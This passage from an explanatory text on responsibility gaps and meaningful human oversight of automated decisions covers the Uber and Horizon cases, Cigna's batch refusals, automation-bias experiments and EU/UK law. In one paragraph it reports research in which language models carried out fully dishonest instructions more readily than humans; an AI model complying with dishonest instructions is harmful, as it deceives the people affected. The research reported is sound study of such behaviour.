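This test is hard to apply without knowing what counts as careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make this point in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* against the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such gaps are acceptable, but they object that the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. The insurer's data team, for example, has no accepted standard for how many honest claimants it may refuse with a cut-off.

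Königs also has his engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone, to set aside the problem of many hands. At the insurer, the data team and the head of claims each relied on the other to be careful, and both were perhaps a little careless not to check. That carelessness is far too slight to justify blaming either of them fully for refusing 40 honest people a day. Königs's case against gaps is strong when they come from a machine's autonomy but much weaker when they come from dividing up the work, though he expects some of his reasoning to carry over.

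Some also dispute the assumption that machines cannot be responsible, as the title of *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* suggests. This dispute matters less in practice, because a claimant who could justly blame a scoring program would still need a person to reopen the claim and a company to pay it.

Some philosophers doubt that a responsibility gap would be a problem. Königs rejects the common worry that people who can escape blame will stop taking care, because a gap arises only where everyone has taken care, so careless people can still be blamed. He adds that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even if they are not to blame. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that responsibility gaps that trouble no one make no sense, because the idea of a gap already implies that something is missing. The disagreement is partly about the word, since Königs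 defines a gap as an absence of responsibility caused by a machine's autonomy, and says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition required the absence to be a problem.

### Four gaps, and what a person's approval changes

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that systems that don't learn can produce gaps too.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise although a person approves each case |
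|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | The reviewer, the data team and the provider all have good excuses |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The reviewer does not know why the score was high |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain decisions to citizens | An official signs the letter, but a contractor wrote the rules |
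| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or will to prevent harm | The reviewer assumes that someone else looks for unfair refusals |

Culpability, which is what Matthias had in mind, is blame for wrongdoing. Moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people can explain why they did something when others ask. A doctor who cannot tell a patient how the software reached a diagnosis fails to meet that expectation, however careful she was. Public accountability is Bovens's mechanism applied to public bodies. It weakens when officials' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whose choices few outsiders examine.

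Active responsibility is the duty of engineers, managers and users to prevent future harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways they can fail to meet it. Some don't recognise the duty, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that limiting her product's effects on privacy is not her job. Others recognise it but lack the training to fulfil it, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

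All four gaps can arise when a person approves each case, but a culpability gap is the least likely, because somebody usually could have done more. If the reviewer's screen showed only a score and gave no access to the invoice, ignorance might excuse the reviewer, but whoever designed the screen would then have to justify the design. There would be a culpability gap only if everyone involved had a good excuse. Khomkhunsorn similarly argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI in general leaves gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability.

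A gap in moral accountability arises much more easily. The bank staff in the earlier interviews could not tell customers why the software had turned them down, and an approval button would not have helped. The insurer is a private company, so the idea of a public accountability gap does not strictly apply to it. It would apply to a benefits office that used the same software, and an official's signature would not close the gap if nobody there could explain the contractor's rules.

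Human approval may even widen the gap in active responsibility. The data team can worry less about errors because a reviewer will look at each claim, and the reviewer can worry less because the software has already assessed it.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, identifies a further problem, the attributability gap, which is easy to miss because a person makes the final choice. He imagines Susan, a recruiter who would normally weigh experience, team spirit and diversity herself, but now follows a program's ranking without knowing how it weighs them. Susan has formally made the decision, but it reflects value judgements that she never endorsed. The gap would remain even if the program happened to share her priorities, since she would not know that it did. To close it, she would need to see and endorse the program's priorities, or be able to change them.

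The insurer's cut-off reflects a judgement of this kind about how many honest claimants the company will refuse in order to stop one fraud. A reviewer can approve claims for years without considering that trade-off.

### Blame on the wrong person, and complaints that go nowhere

In a responsibility gap, no one deserves blame. Outsiders can easily confuse this with two other organisational failures. One is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people blame someone who had little control over what went wrong. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

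In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the writer and former Bank of England economist Dan Davies describes the other failure, which he calls an accountability sink. A passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant cannot change the policy, and the manager who set it never hears the complaint. There may be plenty of blameworthy people, and nobody need blame the attendant, but the person affected has no way to reach someone who could change the outcome.

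The first pedestrian death in a crash with a self-driving car shows why it helps to distinguish missing responsibility from misplaced blame. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed its response for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of operators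 in each car from two to one.

Vasquez spent much of the trip looking at a phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their tendency to become complacent.

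Several people had made choices whose dangers they could have foreseen, so there was no gap in culpability here and the case fails Königs's test. Vasquez was only partly in a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges, even though others had removed several of the safeguards around her. An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. There was also little of an accountability sink, because Uber suspended its tests and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, and the NTSB could question the company in detail.

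The British Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, for shortfalls that did not exist. From 1999, they used Horizon, accounting software from the company that became Fujitsu, which sometimes showed false shortfalls. Post Office staff treated its figures as reliable and demanded that sub-postmasters make up the shortfalls. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office had brought. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

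The sub-postmasters were a pure case of a moral crumple zone, since they could neither inspect nor correct the software used to accuse them. Horizon was also part of an accountability sink. It gave sub-postmasters no way to record that they disputed a shortfall, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Callers to Robodebt's helplines had a similar experience. Some people were clearly to blame, because staff at both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of faults in Horizon while the prosecutions continued. Horizon was not a learning system, so Matthias's argument would never have applied to it, yet it did far more damage than the lift in his example.

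### Whom people blame

These cases might be unusual, but experiments also suggest that people do not assign blame strictly according to control. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports whom people blamed for hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both did, people blamed the machine less than when it alone erred, and less than the human. In Uber's crash, both the human and the machine made mistakes.

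Professionals may also be ready to take the blame themselves. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a future self-driving ambulance that needs no one at the wheel or pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary journey, 21 would hold the crew on board primarily responsible, eight the system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For an emergency journey, the figures were 19, nine and six. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. One participant said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The sample is tiny. Only one respondent had ever used a highly automated driving service, so the results reflect a professional sense of duty more than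 experience with the technology.

People are also willing to blame machines. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who read about an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI system in the others. In all of them, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong with either pilot. They attributed considerable moral responsibility to the AI system and partly excused the humans who worked with it.

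That last finding suggests that managers can avoid some blame by putting software between themselves and the harm. People can do the same with a human intermediary. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Bartling and Fischbacher let one player share out 20 points among four people. The first player could give everyone 5, or give themselves and a second player 9 each and leave the other two with 1 each. They could also let the second player choose. When the second player chose the unequal split, the two losers mainly punished the second player and largely spared the first.

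### How delegation changes conduct

If delegation reduces blame, it may also tempt people to behave worse. Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers, so lying paid. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to let a machine do it, and gave it instructions in one of three ways:

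- They wrote explicit rules, such as what the machine should report when the die showed a 2.
- They chose the examples from which the machine would learn, and these could be honest or dishonest.
- They set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they controlled the machine with a dial. Few people would instruct a machine to report a 6 when the die showed a 2, but many would turn a dial towards profit and let the machine misreport the roll. The pattern also held when participants could choose whether to delegate.

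In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a large language model. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more, but the models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Cheating on die rolls for small sums is very different from refusing insurance claims, and the participants acted alone, with no colleagues, regulators or careers to worry about. Still, the comparison between rules and dials is useful because organisations usually instruct software through goals. A head of claims who would never tell a reviewer to refuse honest people might well ask a provider to cut payouts by 5%. The experiments suggest that vague instructions make this easier, which is a reason to have managers spell out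 what the software should do in difficult cases.

### What liability law settles

Courts can make someone pay without first resolving these questions about responsibility. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simple example. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

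Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers could not be expected to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal applied a legal standard of care to the company and did not need to find any employee who deserved blame.

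Other companies are harder to hold responsible because they only supply the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination in federal court in California. Workday answered that the employers made the hiring decisions.

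In July 2024 the judge let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If Mobley's allegations were true, the employers had delegated part of their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, whose software did more than mechanically apply their criteria. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that a provider cannot always escape a lawsuit by arguing that its customer made the final decision. The CJEU similarly rejected SCHUFA's attempt to place responsibility on the bank.

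California has gone further and addressed Matthias's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove their case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault. An insurer in California could therefore argue that a claimant had entered the wrong date, but not that its software had acted on its own.

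Liability helps people get compensation, and the prospect of paying gives companies some reason to be careful, but it can leave the cause of the error unaddressed. The tribunal could decide Moffatt's case without learning why the chatbot had got the policy wrong, and it noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. A settlement can end a case before anyone has to explain what went wrong.

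Many failures also have no single broken part. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into industrial disasters to argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of their examples is software that American healthcare organisations used to select patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. Compensating one patient would not have changed how the software measured need.

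Paying people who challenge a wrong decision can also be cheaper than finding out what caused it. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses 40 claims a day worth €1,000 each, and one claimant in ten successfully challenges the refusal. Each day, the insurer pays out €4,000 that it owed anyway and keeps €36,000. Unless legal costs and fines exceeded the amount it kept, the company would have little financial reason to investigate why its software misreads dates.

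## When a human check is a real check

The insurer's data team relies on reviewers to catch the 40 or so honest claims a day that its software wrongly recommends refusing. That makes sense only if the reviewers can catch them. Laws and company policies often call for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in a largely automated process. The term covers both a doctor who examines the patient again and a clerk who clicks through a list of 250 names.

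### Five conditions

A human check is real if the reviewer could discover that the software is wrong and could then change the result. For that, a reviewer needs five things:

- Information about the case itself, and not just the software's conclusion. For the burst pipe, this means the plumber's invoice, the start date of the policy and the software's 60% confidence in the date it read.
- Enough time to read that information and think about it.
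- The skill to judge it, which includes knowing the software's weaknesses, such as its trouble with smudged dates.
- The authority to reject the recommendation without asking permission or suffering for it afterwards.
- A real alternative, such as paying the claim or asking the claimant for a clearer copy of the invoice.

Having the authority to reject a decision is easy to confuse with having a useful alternative. A reviewer may be allowed to reject a refusal, for example, but the only other button may return the claim to the queue, where the same software gives it the same score.

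A check that meets four of the conditions can still be worthless. A claims handler with thirty years' experience cannot use that experience if all she sees is a score of 87. The insurer from the earlier examples has this problem. Its reviewers see the score but not the date behind it, so giving them more time would not help.

### A hundred seconds per claim

Time is the easiest condition to test from outside, because the test takes only arithmetic. Suppose the insurer has four reviewers, who each spend seven hours a day on its 1,000 daily claims. Together they have 28 hours, or about 100 seconds per claim. That is a little less than the two minutes the head of claims planned for, and it leaves no time for telephone calls, difficult files or a break.

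A reviewer can catch some errors in a hundred seconds. If the screen shows the date of the damage next to the start date of the policy, with a picture of the invoice below, the reviewer can compare them in 20 seconds. But a hundred seconds is not enough time to ring the plumber or to compare eight photographs with the claimant's description.

If checking a claim properly took five minutes, the insurer would need 12 reviewers instead of four. A cheaper option would be to keep four reviewers and divide their time unevenly. If they spent 30 seconds on each of the 900 claims that the software recommends paying, they would have about 12 minutes for each of the 100 that it recommends refusing. They would miss more invalid claims, but the insurer can absorb that loss far more easily than a family with a flooded kitchen can absorb a wrongful refusal.

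### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records of PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the household insurer's 100 seconds per claim, the same refusals would have taken more than 8,300 hours.

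Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") flagged claims that did not match the company's list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness. A medical director, a doctor employed by the company, then signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told reporters. One director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would allow about eight seconds per claim for someone who did nothing else for seven hours every working day.

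Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the people refused. His doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A medical director signed a letter saying the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed the deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

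If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had the skill to judge these claims and the formal authority to pay them, but neither the patient's file nor the time to read it, so their medical training made no difference. They also received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them no reason to slow down.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The 1.2 seconds is also an average over batches, so we can't tell from it how long anyone spent on a particular claim. But at that rate 50 claims take one minute, which might be enough time to open only one file.

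Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plain language of the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide just because a medical director "pushes the button". California law also lets only a competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge noted that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

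This was a ruling on whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. He also dismissed parts of the case. Three of the six named patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a particular kind of letter and that none of the three had received one. The patients suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence of this. A patient can't easily tell from a refusal letter how carefully anybody read the file.

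In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The patients were due to ask the court in late October to let them represent a wider class, with arguments on that request running until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. As of the August filing, no court had established how Cigna's doctors actually worked.

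### Automation bias

Reviewers who have the file, the time and the authority to disagree may still defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. They may act on a wrong suggestion, such as by approving a refusal although the invoice shows the correct date. They may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it, such as by paying a claim for a staged burglary that got a low score.

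Laziness only partly explains automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice without checking it properly. If the software was right about the last 200 claims, checking the next one carefully seems like a waste of effort, and usually it would be. Because the software is usually right, automation bias is also hard to observe in ordinary work. A reviewer who accepts all advice behaves just like one who accepts only good advice until the software makes a mistake, so researchers plant errors to tell them apart.

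In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, so such training evidently does not fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong recommendations.

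The same problem appears in recruitment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants. Participants who had no AI recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one race, participants followed it in up to about 90% of cases, even though they had the applicants' CVs and were free to choose anyone.

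### Does it help to tell people they are responsible?

Employers often try to make reviewers more careful by telling them they are responsible for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this on licensed hospital doctors in China. The study randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

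Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. The doctor first gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it. The screen then showed a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor went on to the next case. If not, the doctor could revise their own before submitting it.

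The control group received no instructions about responsibility. One group read that the doctor was fully responsible, and another read that doctors and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The group that Liu and Wu call the dynamic group saw reminders about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final accuracy | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy |
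|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | +0.004 (−0.089 to 0.098) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | −0.096 (−0.199 to 0.007) | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 0.717 | +0.125 (0.043 to 0.207) | 0.040 |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy on average, though the interval is wide enough to include a gain or a loss of about nine percentage points. Sharing responsibility equally may have made them less accurate, but the interval just includes zero, so this could be chance. It clearly made their confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. The prompts at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by somewhere between 4 and 21 percentage points, with an average gain of a little more than one extra correct diagnosis over ten cases.

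The groups did not differ significantly in their first diagnoses, so the instructions affected what the doctors did after seeing the AI's advice. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, yet one was the least accurate of the four and the other the most accurate. This is probably because the prompts helped doctors choose which diagnoses to change. But Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so their results can't separate harmful deference from sensible use of good advice.

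The experiment was also small, the doctors knew which instructions they had received, and no patient's health depended on their answers. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, and the prompts may have worked only because they told people to look again. Liu and Wu add that doctors might start to ignore the prompts after seeing them for months.

The insurer can still learn from the experiment's design. A prompt can appear at the moment of disagreement only if the reviewer has already formed an opinion. The insurer's reviewers see the recommendation first, so they have no separate opinion to compare with it. To copy the procedure, they would have to assess each claim before seeing the score, which is hard to do in 100 seconds. The procedure also wouldn't catch claims that the reviewer and the software both get wrong, because no prompt would appear.

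### How much choice a reviewer needs

An organisation can also try to prevent mistakes by removing bad options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action.

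The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI system blocked some of them as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They could also reject every action. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

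Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. Only participants with a single option made better decisions, and they also made them faster. Participants with two options did no better than those with six, probably because the system always blocked the least suitable actions first, and most people would have avoided those anyway.

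The participants were not trained operators, and the flights were simulated. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The AI system also never blocked the correct action in the first nine flights, which no one could guarantee of a real system.

With those reservations, the experiment presents employers with an awkward choice, because supervision improved only once the supervisors had nothing left to decide and contributed only a click. Participants could technically reject everything, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not legally count as human oversight. The insurer's button that sends a claim back to the same queue would be another example.

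### Green's objection to oversight rules

If people are this unreliable as supervisors, a rule that requires human supervision may do harm. The researcher Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He says the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice, overrule good advice and cannot reliably tell one from the other. The policies therefore, he argues, make flawed software look acceptable without fixing it. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

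Green wrote about governments, but his point also applies to the insurer. Its data team would probably have thought the same cut-off too risky if the software had sent the letters itself, yet nobody had measured how many mistakes the reviewers would catch.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan.

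One reply is that people do more in these processes than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and providing someone to hold accountable. A claimant may value talking to a person who listens, even if that person spots no more errors than the software. Crootof and colleagues still want lawmakers to state what the person is there for and give that person what the role requires.

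Sterz and colleagues accept Green's evidence but not his pessimism. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a supervisor can be effective with enough power over the outcome, suitable access to information, self-control and the right intentions. On this view, the experiments show what happens when one of these is missing. Self-control and intentions are useful additions to the five conditions, since a reviewer may be able to catch an error but not care enough to do so.

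Green's objection is very persuasive against rules that only require a person to be present. It has less force against rules that spell out the conditions and require proof that the oversight works, as his own proposal does. His approval process might have stopped the insurer from adopting its cut-off, but it could not have detected the misread date on one plumber's invoice.

### What the law counts as human involvement

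Suppose a reviewer at the insurer has approved every recommendation for a year. This does not show whether the check was real, because the software might have been right every time. To find out, someone would have to know how the reviewer worked or measure how many wrong recommendations the reviewer catches. Three laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom approach the question differently.

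| Law | Test | If the test is not met |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Did the decision rest on more than automated processing? | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Did a person have meaningful involvement in taking the decision? | The decision is generally allowed, with safeguards for the person affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does the design of a high-risk system let people oversee it effectively? | The provider has breached its duty, but the decision on the individual case can stand |

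#### The GDPR's "solely automated" decisions

Regulators do not let a company escape Article 22 by having an employee click a button, although the word "solely" in the article would allow this if read literally. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises guidance from British and European regulators that reviewers must actually check a recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling went further by treating a score as a decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it.

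Courts have also examined what human reviewers actually did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in some of these decisions. Article 22 would therefore probably still apply to the insurer if its reviewer approved everything without looking, at least if the case reached a court that could demand evidence from the company.

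In a much larger case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, as its French counterpart, CNIL, announced in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, Euronext reports. Because the authority found no human involvement, the fine gives little guidance on how much would have been enough.

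#### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has written the stricter reading into law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules apply from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The Act leaves the word "meaningful" to be worked out in practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decisions in March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In November 2026, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. The draft's requirements are close to the five conditions. The reviewer should review the decision while they can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority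 to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They should review every decision, because spot checks leave the remaining cases with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

The draft does not set a minimum time, but a company would struggle to explain how anyone could consider the relevant data in 1.2 seconds. The five conditions describe what a reviewer is able to do, but in the draft the ICO expects the reviewer to actually do it.

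The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example that closely matches the reviewer who approves everything. Software rates job applicants green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review all the applications, but reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked to confirm each one. Applicants for the same job can therefore get either a human decision or a solely automated one, depending on their rating.

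Most employers the ICO dealt with believed their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested they were using it to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the software's scores when many people applied.

One part of the ICO's draft could help companies that use simple systems. It says that a system applying a rule set in advance by a person is not necessarily making a decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards. A British insurer with a system like PxDx might argue that its software merely compares codes with a list that doctors wrote. That argument would be weak, because refusing a patient's claim involves far more personal information than rejecting a type of card, but the boundary between applying a rule and making a decision is not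 sharp.

The British test matters less than it used to, because failing it has milder consequences. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO describes the change as moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most household claims, the insurer could now tell claimants that its software decides and let them contest the result before a person. A general prohibition gives companies a reason to keep a reviewer who does nothing, because the reviewer's presence appears to make the process lawful. The British approach weakens that incentive, but leaves claimants to start the challenge themselves.

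#### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

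These duties cover most of the five conditions, although neither article mentions time, unless "support" includes it. But even if a provider complied fully with Article 14 and gave the insurer a well-designed screen, a clear warning about automation bias and an easy way to reject recommendations, the reviewer could still approve everything. An inspector might ask whether the insurer had chosen and supported the reviewer properly, but Article 14 does not invalidate an approval because the reviewer never opened the file. These duties would probably not apply to the household insurer anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not household claims.

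Both versions of the GDPR could therefore expose the reviewer who approves everything, but only if somebody can find out what the reviewer did before each approval. The ICO's draft tells organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision. If the insurer records only a name, a time and the word "approved", the entry will look the same whether the reviewer studied the invoice or never opened it.

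## What decision records and logs must contain

A log is a record of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. A typical entry has a name, a time and the word "approved". An insurer's log might show that the scoring program produced a score of 87 at 14:02, that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 14:03 and that the payment system sent a refusal letter at 16:05. These entries could help an engineer find out why letters were going out late, but they wouldn't show a claimant why the insurer refused to pay.

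A decision record covers one decision and states what the insurer decided, who decided it, under which rule, on what evidence and how to challenge it. Some of this can come straight from a log, but other parts, such as the reasons, have to come from a person or from a rule that a person wrote. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome of a decision but often lose the step between them. People who see only the outcome then assume it means more than it does. For example, after a company releases an image for a single campaign, a later employee may assume that anyone can use it for anything. The insurer's appeals employee made a similar mistake on finding a file marked "refused, suspected fraud".

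Brandes thinks a decision record is worth making when the matter was open to doubt and people who took no part in the decision will rely on the result. If the insurer's website rejects a photograph because the file is too large, a log entry is enough, since there was nothing to settle.

### What to keep at each stage

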